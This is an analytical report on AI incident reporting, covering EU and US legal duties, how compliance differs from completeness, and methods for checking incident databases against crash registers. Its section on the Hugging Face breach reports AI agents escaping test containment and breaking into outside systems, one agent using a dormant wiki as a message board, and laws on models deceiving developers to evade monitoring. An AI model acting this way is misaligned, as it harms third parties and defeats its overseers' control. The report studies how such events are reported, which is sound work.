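Companies rarely report their failures voluntarily to a public register, but some laws require them to tell a regulator. Wei and Heim found that, as of July 2025, only China and the European Union had adopted such a requirement for general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks. California, New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. Each law covers only certain companies and kinds of event, so even if every company complied, regulators would have records of only a small part of the harm that AI does.

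### The EU's duty for high-risk systems

Article 3(49) of the EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
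- serious harm to property or the environment

A traveller is harmed if she misses a flight because an airline's chatbot gave her the wrong rules, but this harm is not on the list.

Article 73 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that developed it, to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority of the country where they occurred. High-risk systems include those used in recruitment, credit scoring, education and law enforcement, as well as safety components in products such as lifts and toys. The provider normally has 15 days to report after it becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which harms people in several countries. To meet the deadline, a provider can send an incomplete report and finish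 it later. National authorities must pass every report to the European Commission immediately, but the article doesn't require anyone to publish them.

In July 2026 the EU postponed many of its rules on high-risk systems through an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Those sections now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for products. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, so its original start date of 2 August 2026 probably stands. This may make little practical difference, because the rules that decide which systems are high-risk are in Section 1 of Chapter III, and until they apply there is arguably no system for Article 73 to cover.

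Older systems may remain exempt from the reporting duty even after 2027. Legal 500 notes that a high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. A bank that bought credit-scoring software in 2026 and did not change it could therefore cause a great deal of harm with it without triggering the reporting duty.

Article 73 also leaves some events to other regulators. Under the AI Act, providers of AI in medical devices have to report only breaches of fundamental rights. If a diagnostic tool misses a tumour and the patient dies, the report belongs in the separate system for medical devices. An analyst who looked only at reports made under the AI Act would count that death as unreported, although another regulator might have a full account of it.

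Much of what must be reported depends on how the Commission interprets the four outcomes. The Act required it to issue guidance by 2 August 2025. According to its consultation notice, *AI Act* (2025), the Commission published a draft on 26 September and invited comments until 7 November. It appears not to have published a final version.

The European Commission's draft guidance defines malfunctions broadly but limits which results must be reported. Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance* lists misclassifications, large drops in accuracy, downtime and unexpected behaviour as possible malfunctions. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* explains that infringements of fundamental rights are reportable only if they significantly interfere with those rights on a large scale. One example is credit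 scoring that excludes people whose names come from certain regions. Wrongly rejecting a single applicant would probably not meet this threshold.

The draft can be criticized for assuming that a serious incident involves one system and a single occurrence. Suppose a hospital uses one company's software to rank patients by urgency and another's to book their appointments. Each works as its maker intended, but together they keep sending one group of patients to the back of the queue, and some become seriously ill. Each provider could reasonably say that its own system did not malfunction. Harm that builds up gradually raises a similar difficulty, since there may be no single day on which a serious incident occurred. The criticism is weaker for gradual harm, because the draft's own examples of discrimination are patterns that emerge over many decisions, but the draft contains nothing comparable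 for harm that emerges from several systems at once.

### The EU's duty for the most capable models

Article 55 separately covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable models, whose failures could cause large-scale harm. Their providers must track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission says that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This should ease the fear of lawsuits that McGregor blames for companies' silence, though a report might still help someone suing the company.

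The duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The EU's Code of Practice, which providers can sign to help show that they comply, partly clarifies the vague requirement to report "without undue delay". It allows five days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. There is no obvious deadline for reporting a model that misbehaves without any concrete consequence.

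Article 55 applies to the few companies that build these models, but much of the harm occurs in products that other companies build with them. Suppose a small firm uses a large model to run a dieting app, and the app's advice puts a user in hospital. The app may not be high-risk, in which case Article 73 would not apply to the firm. Article 55 would apply to the model's developer, but the developer may never hear of the case.

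### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all require developers of frontier models, the most advanced ones, to report "critical safety incidents". Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the three laws define the term identically. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, with thresholds ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth requires no injury and covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

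SB 53's bodily injury threshold applies only when someone has stolen or tampered with a model, or its developer has lost control of it. A wrongful arrest, the use of a cloned voice to empty a savings account, or a chatbot's bad medical advice would ordinarily fall outside all four of the law's reporting categories. A state's records of everyday harm could therefore be close to zero percent complete even if every developer obeyed the law.

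Under SB 53, developers have 15 days to report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority. The reports are confidential, but from 2027 the office must publish an anonymised, aggregated summary each year. The RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report to a new office within New York's Department of Financial Services. Arnold and Llerena complain that the state laws require little more than the date of the incident and a brief summary of it.

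The United States has no general federal duty to report AI incidents, although operators of automated vehicles must report crashes to the road-safety regulator. H.R. 9333, the bill that McGregor hopes will lead to federal reporting, does not appear to have become law.

### Compliance can be high when completeness is low

Compliance with a reporting law is the share of legally reportable events that companies reported. The denominator for completeness is much larger because it also includes harms that the law does not cover.

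Suppose that AI systems do harm 45,000 times in one country in one year. The law covers 1,000 of those cases, and companies report 900 of them. Compliance is 90 percent, which most regulators would be pleased with. But the regulator's file is only 2 percent complete, because 900 is 2 percent of 45,000. Prosecuting the companies that kept quiet about the other 100 would raise completeness to 2.2 percent at most. If every report concerns a harm that the law covers, the two fractions are related as follows:

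completeness = compliance × share of harms that are legally reportable

Legislators who wanted a fuller record would therefore do better to widen the definition of a reportable incident, even if companies then complied less often. If the law covered 9,000 of the 45,000 harms and companies reported only half of those, they would still report 4,500.

| | Narrow duty | Wide duty |
|---|---|---|
| Harms that occurred | 45,000 | 45,000 |
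| Legally reportable | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Reported | 900 | 4,500 |
| Compliance | 90% | 50% |
| Completeness | 2% | 10% |

The regulator's file becomes five times as complete even though compliance falls by almost half, so the compliance figure alone would make this look like a failure.

Cautious companies may report events that the law does not cover, and counting those reports overstates compliance. If the regulator in the narrow case received 50 such reports on top of the 900, an analyst who divided 950 by 1,000 would put compliance at 95 percent instead of 90. Under the American laws, a required report may also concern a model that deceived its developer but hurt nobody. An analyst must count that report when measuring compliance but exclude it when estimating how many harms the file contains.

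Nobody appears to have measured what share of AI harms is legally reportable. A researcher could start by drawing 200 incidents at random from the AIID and asking two lawyers to decide independently which ones meet a given law's definition. If they agreed on 20, the share would be 10 percent of the database's incidents. The share of all harms would probably be lower, because journalists are more likely to write about a death than a wrongly refused loan.

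### Whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI said five days later that its agents were responsible. The agents took no customer data, according to the AIM's entry on the breach, the OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026).

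OpenAI reported the breach to the EU. A Commission spokesman confirmed on 23 July that a notification had arrived but would not describe it (Swissinfo, *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*). It is less clear whether the law required this report. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) think this breach was reportable but that future ones may not be.

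The main difficulty is that the breach began in a test. The AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development of models not yet on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reported that nobody was sure which rule governs a model that escapes from a contained test and affects real systems.

OpenAI's agents ran on two models. One, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already available in Europe, so OpenAI had a duty to report serious incidents involving it, as Digital SME's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* argues. The other, which OpenAI said was mainly responsible, was an internal research model that it had never released. If the unreleased model had acted alone, OpenAI would have had a much stronger case for not reporting the incident to the AI Office.

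The Commission may not accept that argument. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* summarises a Euronews report in which a Commission official argued that the Act can apply when a model breaks out of a test and affects the EU market. It also notes that outside experts doubt this. The AI Office has asked for more information from OpenAI and from Anthropic, whose models broke into three organisations during tests. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) relays Euronews's account that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the office found them insufficient. The requests do not establish that either company broke the law, and no court has ruled on the exemption.

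In the United States the answer is probably no. The breach injured nobody and came nowhere near $1 billion in damage, which leaves only the deception category. Arnold and Llerena divide it into three conditions, all of which the event must meet:

1. The model used deceptive techniques against its developer. OpenAI's agents did get round their restrictions, but they may simply have used every available means to finish the task, and in July there was no public evidence on whether they had tried to hide it.
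2. It did so outside an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour. This condition is arguably met, since OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills and had not planned for an attack on a real company.
3. The event demonstrated a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest to satisfy, because the breach did limited damage and was a long way from mass injury.

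They also object that the law makes reporting depend on whether a model was deceptive. A developer often cannot tell this until someone has investigated, and the purpose of a report is to start the investigation.

A similar breach by an unreleased model might therefore not be reportable anywhere in the United States, and might be reportable in the EU only if the Commission's official is right. The original breach was one of the most widely discussed AI incidents of the year. If the laws barely cover such an event, a lack of reports to a regulator is weak evidence that nothing went wrong.

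### Why outsiders cannot measure compliance

In principle, an outsider could test compliance without access to companies' internal records by collecting publicly known events, keeping those that meet the legal definition, and checking whether the regulator holds a report on each one. If the regulator held reports on 30 of 40 such events, compliance for publicly known events would be 75 percent. The figure for all reportable events would probably be lower, because a company has more reason to report a failure that the regulator will read about anyway.

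A researcher cannot match the events she knows of to company reports if the reports are confidential. An annual total, such as the one California plans to publish, helps only a little. Suppose she knows of 40 reportable events and the state announces that it received 25 reports. If each report covers one event, companies failed to report at least 15, and compliance cannot exceed 62.5 percent. If the state instead announced 60 reports, she would learn almost nothing, because they might include all 40 of the events she knows of or none of them.

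OpenAI's record in Europe shows how little outsiders can establish, even when journalists ask questions. By September 2026, three events involving its agents had become public: the Hugging Face breach, the use of a dormant German wiki as a message board, and activity on RubyGems, an online software registry.

ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026) reported that the Commission had confirmed receiving a report on the wiki but declined to give the date. Eleven days later, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* stated that OpenAI had not reported the wiki case, and quoted a Commission spokesperson as confirming that there was no formal report on RubyGems. The Commission's on-the-record confirmation is better evidence about the wiki than Euractiv's statement, but the document that would settle the matter is confidential.

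If all three events were legally reportable, OpenAI reported two of them according to the Commission and one according to Euractiv. But the law may not have required it to report all three. The Next Web observed that nobody had shown any measurable harm from the wiki episode, and OpenAI says its agents used RubyGems for harmless tasks. If only the Hugging Face breach was reportable, OpenAI's compliance was 100 percent. The public facts are therefore compatible with compliance rates of 33, 67 and 100 percent, and even three events would be too few for a reliable rate.

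Regulators could fix much of this without releasing full reports. They could publish the developer's name and the date of each event, or let researchers submit a list of public events and tell them how many had been reported. Arnold and Llerena suggest that laws could let companies anonymise and combine their reports, so that they are not punished for finding problems. That might well produce more reports, but it would make matching reports to public events impossible, even for the regulator, unless someone kept a confidential key.

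According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the AI Office can demand documents and obtain access to models, so it is better placed than any outsider to find unreported incidents. But it would still have trouble finding incidents that the companies had overlooked. Outside researchers discovered the wiki episode, and Anthropic found its three break-ins only after it reviewed more than 140,000 test runs. Article 73's 15 days begin when a company becomes aware of an incident, so a company that fails to find an incident because it never looked has not missed the deadline.

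## Where incidents are lost and which kinds are lost most

A company cannot report an incident it has overlooked, and incidents can also be lost at several later stages. Mengesha and colleagues describe the route into a public database as a funnel with six filters, all of which an incident must pass.

| Filter | What has to happen | An incident that would stop here |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Somebody is able to notice the harm | A hiring program rejects a qualified applicant, who assumes that someone else was better |
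| Attribution | Somebody recognises it as an AI failure | A pensioner realises that a caller tricked her, but not that software generated his voice |
| Recording | Somebody makes a record, and it survives | A shop deletes its chatbot's transcripts after 30 days |
| Disclosure | The record reaches someone who reports it | A hospital investigates a misdiagnosis and keeps the findings to itself |
| Capture | The register picks up the report | A local newspaper covers the case, but no contributor reads it |
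| Scope | The report fits the register's definition | An editor turns down a study of biased lending because it names no specific event |

Suppose 1,000 incidents occur and each filter passes 70 percent of those that reach it. Detection leaves 700, attribution 490, recording 343, disclosure 240, capture 168 and scope 118. The register is then about 12 percent complete, although no single filter looks especially bad. If each filter passed 50 percent, only 16 incidents would remain, which is less than 2 percent. These figures are illustrative, because Mengesha and colleagues give no pass rates.

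If the analyst counts the total using the register's own definition, incidents outside that definition aren't missing, so the scope filter loses only incidents that the editors wrongly reject. If the editors made no such mistakes and each of the other five filters passed 70 percent of incidents, the register would be 17 percent complete.

Completeness rises in proportion to each filter's pass rate. Raising a pass rate from 10 to 20 percent doubles the number of incidents that get through, while raising one from 80 to 90 percent adds only an eighth. More editors would improve capture, but they would not recover an incident that went unreported because a job applicant never suspected the hiring program.

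### When multiplying gives the wrong answer

Multiplying the pass rates is correct if each rate covers only the incidents that passed the previous filters. If the analyst instead measures each rate across all incidents, the product will be wrong when the filters are correlated, meaning that an incident's chance of passing one is related to its chance of passing another.

Suppose half of all incidents are loud, such as car crashes, and half are quiet, such as unfair loan refusals. Loud incidents pass each filter 90 percent of the time and quiet ones 50 percent. The average is 70 percent, and multiplying that average across all six filters again gives 12 percent. But 53 percent of the loud incidents and 1.6 percent of the quiet ones get through all six, which makes the register 27 percent complete. The register is also heavily skewed toward loud incidents, which make up 97 percent of its entries.

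Multiplying average rates can also overestimate how many incidents get through when the filters are correlated. Companies may be most careful to record their serious failures and least willing to publish them. Imagine equal numbers of serious and minor failures. A company records 80 percent of the serious ones and 20 percent of the minor ones, but would publish 20 percent of the serious ones and 80 percent of the minor ones. Each filter averages 50 percent, so multiplying gives 25 percent, but only 16 percent of the failures are both recorded and published.

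An incident may also reach a register by more than one route. If the company stays silent, the victim can still go to a journalist or a court. Two independent routes that each deliver 12 percent of incidents would together deliver about 23 percent. An analyst who multiplied the filters' pass rates along only one route would underestimate completeness.

### Loud incidents and quiet ones

Mengesha and colleagues expect an incident to be likely to enter the databases if it is sudden, dramatic, new and obviously about AI. Their examples are a fatal self-driving crash that a regulator investigates and a shocking chatbot reply that goes viral. Chatbot conversations about self-harm rarely enter the databases unless someone is physically hurt.

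Press coverage matters partly because it gives contributors more chances to notice an incident. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed 962 AIID incidents, each with between one and 58 reports attached. If each article had a 5 percent chance of reaching a contributor, independently of the others, an incident's chance of entering the database would rise from 5 percent with one article to 95 percent with 58.

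Richards and colleagues accept that sampling bias heavily affects the AIID's statistics, and that press reports usually lack the technical detail engineers need. They argue that the database is more useful for studying how people and institutions respond to AI failures. For example, many incidents in which a large technology company had both built and deployed the system drew few or no formal responses. Incidents with no known developer or deployer, mostly deepfakes, prompted the greatest demand for new laws. This is a sensible use of the data, but the same bias could affect it. If journalists mainly cover deepfakes that have already caused an outcry, the database will exaggerate how often deepfakes cause one.

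Country and language also affect which incidents are recorded. Besides the AIAAIC's large share of American incidents, Agarwal and Nene counted 59 in the United Kingdom and 21 in India, which has about 20 times as many people. The UK therefore had roughly 60 times as many recorded incidents per person. Heavier use of AI in Britain may explain some of this gap, but it is unlikely to explain all of it.

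Large companies attract attention as well. *Whose Risks Count?* examined 1,901 recorded incidents involving companies that file reports with the US securities regulator, and Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft accounted for 76 percent of them. These companies have enormous numbers of users, so they may simply cause more incidents. Factors other than size also attract coverage. In May 2024 the AIID listed Cruise, a robotaxi company with a fleet of about 950 cars, as the deployer in 12 incidents, compared with 21 for Amazon, a far larger company.

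Slow and widely spread harms are much easier to miss. Mengesha and colleagues describe a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people from certain postcodes. No applicant can afford to bring a case, and no journalist covers the story. The lender eventually replaces the model without anyone identifying the pattern. Such an incident could be lost at almost every filter, so translating more newspapers would not be enough to recover it.

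Company disclosures are unlikely to fill this gap. *Whose Risks Count?* checked whether companies' filings mentioned the relevant type of risk before or after each incident. The filings did not mention it at either time for 33 percent of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, and 98 percent of harms to society, such as damage to the supply of news or to democratic processes. One example of harm to society was a change to Google's search algorithms that cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80 percent. All of these incidents were already in a public database, so the study measures what companies tell investors, not what the databases miss.

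Victims without money or influence may struggle to get an adequate response even after their case becomes public, and people who expect to be ignored have less reason to come forward. Richards and colleagues found tentative evidence that organisations harmed by AI receive more substantial responses, such as a formal investigation instead of a blog post, than individual users do.

Harmful events in financial markets are especially hard to attribute to a particular AI system. If hundreds of trading programs sell at once and prices collapse, each program may have worked as its owner intended. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* includes this sort of herd behaviour among the failures that can emerge when many AI agents interact. An investor sees only that she has lost money, which is a normal risk of investing, and trading firms have commercial reasons to keep their programs secret, so an AIID editor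 would have no system to name. In May 2024, the AIAAIC had 40 incidents in banking and financial services, compared with 86 in the car industry, but we cannot tell from these numbers whether harmful market events are rare or just hard to recognise.

### Why companies avoid written records

Under tort law, people suing for damages must show that they were harmed, and they can demand relevant documents from the company they are suing through discovery. McGregor thinks this is why companies avoid documenting harm.

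The risk is growing. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, and McGregor notes that about 2,000 other lawsuits were awaiting the result. He sees the litigation as part of a wider trend towards treating software as a product that can be legally defective.

Fear of lawsuits can affect how a company records incidents, as well as whether it discloses them. Suppose an engineer discovers that a chatbot has given 300 users dangerous advice about doses. She could write a memo titled "300 users put at risk", or she could file a bug report saying that answers about doses are unreliable. Both might lead to the same repair, but the bug report would be less useful to someone suing the company or to a researcher counting incidents, because it doesn't mention that anyone was in danger.

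Companies seem to say little publicly about their incidents. Richards and colleagues report that only 5.8 percent of new AIID incidents have had an official response from a developer or deployer since the database began tracking responses in 2023. *Whose Risks Count?* found that companies reported 33 of 1,901 incidents, or 1.7 percent, in their filings. These figures fit McGregor's argument, but they don't establish that lawsuits are the reason. Most companies have no duty to respond publicly, and a filing needs to cover only what matters to investors. One misleading image in Google's search results, for example, is unlikely to matter to Alphabet's investors.

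Lawsuits can also bring incidents to light. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* counted 173 suits involving generative AI and similar systems filed from 2023 to 2025, but warns that many cases settle out of court and others take months or years to resolve. Incidents are probably lost most often when the harm is too small for any one victim to sue over, because the company still has a reason to avoid keeping a record and no lawsuit reveals what happened.

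The paper concludes that voluntary schemes will not persuade developers to share embarrassing near misses, and that some reporting will have to be compulsory. It also admits that insurers have sometimes helped their customers hide damaging information, which is notable because several of its authors come from the insurance industry.

### Incidents that surfaced months later

Some incidents are disclosed only months after they happen. In September 2026, Google confirmed intrusions that had taken place in May. An OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June, and the government received the report 84 days later, on 10 September.

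Disclosure appears to have been the last obstacle in both cases, since each company had to know about the events before it could confirm or report them. Slow detection may also have caused some of the delay. The two dates alone don't show when OpenAI noticed the access. If it noticed on 1 September, detection took 75 of the 84 days and disclosure nine. If it noticed on 19 June, nearly all of the delay came from disclosure. Detection was clearly the problem with Anthropic's three break-ins, which the company found only when it went back through its test runs.

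An analyst who counted known incidents in August would have missed the Medicare case and had no way to tell it was missing. She also cannot use the cases that surfaced to work out how many did not, because two late discoveries are compatible with either no hidden incidents or 200. Statistical corrections for reporting delay can help account for late reports, but not for incidents that are never reported.

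### Completeness can drift

A register's completeness can change with news coverage, even if its editors, its definition of an incident and the law all stay the same. Coverage of one kind of incident may fall as it becomes common. The first lawyer to cite a court case that a chatbot had invented made international news, but after hundreds of similar cases, another might not make the local paper. Greater public attention to AI tends to increase coverage.

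The detection rate can also change over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* points out that AI agents often fail silently, producing plausible but wrong results while appearing to work normally. If companies give agents more work and check less of it, a larger share of failures could go unnoticed.

The paper's authors suspect that growing underreporting outweighs greater attention in the AIID, and their data allow a rough test of this. Between 2023 and 2025, the AIID's yearly count of incidents involving generative or frontier AI roughly doubled, while business spending on access to the leading models grew 25-fold. Incidents per dollar fell to 8.7 percent of their 2023 level. There are two extreme explanations:

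- Completeness stayed the same, and each dollar of use became 91 percent less harmful.
- Each dollar of use remained equally harmful, and completeness fell by 91 percent. A register that was 10 percent complete in 2023 would have been about 0.9 percent complete in 2025.

The truth could be any mixture of the two, and spending is only a rough measure of use.

A second comparison is with lawsuits involving generative AI, which roughly tripled over the same period. If the proportion of harms that led to a lawsuit stayed constant, the AIID's completeness fell by about 28 percent, a much smaller drop. But that proportion may well have risen as lawyers found arguments that worked. The lawsuits also include copyright disputes over training data, many of which the AIID would not count as incidents.

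The paper also combines the AIID's counts with lawsuits and with figures that OpenAI and Anthropic publish about misuse of their systems. Relative to a broad index of AI use, this combined measure fell to 19.6 percent of its 2023 level by 2025. Without the AIID, it fell only to 30.9 percent. The AIID therefore grew more slowly than the other sources, as one would expect if its completeness were falling. However, the companies' figures rise when the companies search harder for misuse, and they include content that was removed before it did harm. Some of the 2023 data are also missing.

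There is weak evidence that the AIID's completeness is falling and no good evidence of a large fall. The paper also finds that AI seems to be getting more reliable per use, but if its claim about underreporting is correct, some of that apparent improvement comes from failures going unreported.

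## Checking a database against a fuller register

None of those comparisons gives the AIID's completeness in any single year. The most direct way to estimate it is to take a fuller record of the same kind of event, called a reference register, and look up each of its records in the database. The estimate is the fraction found.

Suppose a state regulator has several thousand crash reports about self-driving cars. An analyst picks 200 at random and finds 12 in the AIID, so she estimates that the AIID is 6 percent complete for those crashes. Unlike a comparison of two totals, this method counts an incident only if it appears in both lists. Duplicates, near misses and crashes from other states may make the AIID larger, but they do not raise the estimate.

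### Deciding whether two records match

Two records of the same crash can look different. The regulator's form might give a junction, a time and the vehicle's identification number, while a newspaper might mention only "a robotaxi" that hit a van downtown on Tuesday night. The analyst should therefore write down her matching rule before she starts. She might require the same company, locations within a kilometre, dates within three days and no contradiction between the two accounts.

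A strict matching rule will miss some true matches, often because a date is wrong. Abraham and colleagues, for example, date the incident in which a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian to October 2023 in one part of their paper and January 2023 in another. A loose rule will accept false matches, which do more damage when the database is sparse. Suppose 12 of the 200 sampled crashes are in the AIID. If the analyst overlooks one in ten of the true matches, she loses about one match. If she also wrongly links 2 percent of the other 188 crashes to AIID entries, she gains almost four, and the two errors together raise her estimate from 6 to 7.3 percent.

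She can correct for both errors if she knows how common they are, for instance because a second person has checked some of her decisions against the full case files:

completeness = (share found − false-match rate) ÷ (1 − missed-match rate − false-match rate)

With the figures above, this is (0.073 − 0.02) ÷ (1 − 0.1 − 0.02), which brings the estimate back to 6 percent.

### How much depends on the sample

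Even with perfect matching, another random sample of 200 crashes might have produced nine matches or 16. The usual textbook formula gives a 95 percent interval of 2.7 to 9.3 percent, but it works badly when the share is close to zero. If the analyst had found no matches, it would have given an interval of 0 to 0 percent, wrongly implying that the AIID certainly held none of the thousands of crashes she didn't check.

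The Wilson interval avoids this. If *p* is the share found, *n* is the sample size and *z* is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval, its limits are:

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

The limits are about 3.5 and 10.2 percent for 12 matches in 200, and 0 and 1.9 percent for no matches in 200. A sample four times as large would roughly halve the width, so 48 matches in 800 would give 4.6 to 7.9 percent. The interval accounts only for random sampling error, not for false matches or for crashes missing from the reference register.

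### The AIID and California's collision reports

Abraham and colleagues' comparison of the AIID with California's collision reports seems to be the closest anyone has come to such a check. They report that state law requires every company testing autonomous vehicles on public roads to report a collision within ten days or face penalties. They took 75 self-driving incidents from the AIID, dated July 2014 to February 2025, and compared the monthly counts from 2019 onwards with the state's. The California file contained 793 collision reports in total.

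Monthly counts ranged from 0 to 4 in the AIID and from 0 to 22 in California, and the two series were only weakly correlated (0.123). Journalists may take time to report a crash, so Abraham and colleagues also shifted the AIID series by up to six months in either direction. The highest correlation, at a shift of two months, was still only 0.199 and not statistically significant. They conclude that late reporting is not the main reason the series differ, although the average delay in the AIID set was 170 days.

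They next sorted each month into one of six phases borrowed from epidemiology, such as "rare occurrence" and "rapid expansion", first using the AIID's counts and then using California's. The two versions agreed in 15.3 percent of months, compared with 9.7 percent expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.062. This test put the AIID at a disadvantage because it had no incidents in 54 percent of months. Those months fell into a phase that California's series never entered, so the two could not have agreed in more than 46 percent of months. Any small sample of collisions, even a representative one, would have many empty months.

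The California file recorded six to eight Cruise collisions a month before the company suspended operations in October 2023, and almost none afterward. Over the six months after the suspension, the number of self-driving incidents in the AIID rose slightly, which Abraham and colleagues attribute to a burst of media coverage. The rise was small enough to be chance, but the AIID's count did not reflect the drop in Cruise's collisions.

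These results do not measure the AIID's completeness, because Abraham and colleagues compared monthly totals and did not match individual records. A database that held exactly one in ten of each month's collisions would correlate perfectly with California's counts while being only 10 percent complete. A random sample of collisions can also correlate weakly with the full counts. If California had ten collisions in an average month, with a standard deviation of five, and each had a 5 percent chance of entering the AIID, the expected correlation would be about 0.34. The 95 percent interval around the measured correlation of 0.123 extends to about 0.33, so chance variation in small monthly counts could explain much of the weak correlation.

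The paper does allow a rough upper limit on the AIID's completeness. If all 75 of the AIID's self-driving incidents were among the 793 California collisions, the AIID would contain 9.5 percent of those collisions. The true figure must be lower, because some of the 75 happened before 2019 or outside California. The 75 also include allegations that Tesla misrepresented its driver-assistance software, and an incident in which the navigation app Waze sent drivers towards a wildfire. The limit holds only if each entry covers one collision and the automatic classifier found all of the AIID's self-driving incidents.

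A researcher could replace this limit with an estimate fairly easily by looking up the AIID's 75 incidents in the California file and counting the matches. Looking up California's 793 collisions in the AIID would give the same number but take longer. The researcher would also have to check whether the state's reporting duty covers robotaxis in paid service as well as those being tested.

The paper's dates also need checking. Abraham and colleagues say the overlap runs for 85 months, from January 2019 to February 2025, but that period is only 74 months long. The 85 is probably not a misprint, because 15.3 percent agreement corresponds to 13 months out of 85 and to no whole number out of 74. The paper's numbering of the months suggests that the California series does begin in January 2019. If so, 85 months would run to January 2026, 11 months after the AIID set ends. If the calculation treated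 those 11 months as having no AIID incidents, the correlation and the kappa are both unreliable. The paper also gives California's lowest monthly count as zero, but elsewhere reports at least one collision in every month. The broad finding that the AIID tracks California's collisions poorly may well hold after a correction, but the exact figures should not carry much weight until someone corrects them.

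Abraham and colleagues argue that experts who read the AIID's reports can still work out when the danger changed. They identify two such moments, Cruise's arrival in June 2022 and its exit in October 2023. The nearest turning points in California's data came six months before the first and two months before the second. The fit is reasonable, but it would be more convincing if the experts had not already known when Cruise arrived and left, as anyone who follows the industry does.

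### The federal crash order

A second possible yardstick covers the whole United States. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the country's road-safety regulator, has required named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes. Its order distinguishes automated driving systems, which do all the driving in at least some conditions, from "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while the driver stays attentive. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires a report only if the system was in use at some point between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of the crash, and the crash had one of the following results:

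| Result of the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user struck | Report within 5 days | Report within 5 days |
| Vehicle towed away | Report within 5 days | No report |
| Property damage likely to exceed $1,000 | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Property damage of $1,000 or less | Report by the 15th of the next month, but only if the automated vehicle hit something or no other vehicle was involved | No report |

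A driver who backs into a stationary robotaxi and does $600 of damage therefore creates no federal record, provided nobody is hurt. The 2025 amendment, which took effect on 16 June, introduced the damage threshold. It also gave companies five days to report the most serious crashes, some of which they previously had to report within one day, and ended most duplicate reports. The law firm Sidley, in *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, judges that the amendment "significantly eases" some of the obligations. An analyst who compared the AIID with the federal file before and after the change might find that the AIID had become more complete, but only because the federal file no longer included the minor crashes that the AIID lacked.

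The file can also list one crash several times. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, a page that accompanies the published data, companies file updates when they learn more, and two companies may report the same crash if they have different information. NHTSA adds a "Same Incident ID" to let users group these reports, but the ID may be wrong or missing if a vehicle's identification number is wrong or missing. The analyst has to group the reports before sampling, or crashes with several reports will be more likely to be selected.

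Matching is harder because NHTSA publishes only the month of each crash and withholds the last six digits of the vehicle identification number. Companies can also ask it to keep their account of the crash confidential. If one company had eight similar crashes in August, a researcher with a newspaper article about one of them may be unable to tell which record describes it. NHTSA could solve this by matching a list of AIID incidents against its own unredacted file and publishing only the number of matches.

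### Late and missing crash reports

The federal file can be incomplete even though companies are legally required to report crashes. NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla on 19 August 2025. In *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025), NHTSA wrote that Tesla had submitted numerous reports several months or more after the crashes, although most had been due within one or five days of the company learning of them. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

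NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), a letter sent to Tesla two months later, lists 123 reports that may have been late. This is about 5 percent of the 2,308 driver-assistance crashes that Tesla had reported by that August, according to heise online's *US authority investigates*. In the letter, NHTSA also asks whether any of Tesla's data sources might still be incomplete, and why Tesla had not reported a crash that killed four people, which NHTSA identified from an article in the *Independent*. That question does not establish that Tesla was required to report the crash. NHTSA does not appear to have published the outcome of the audit.

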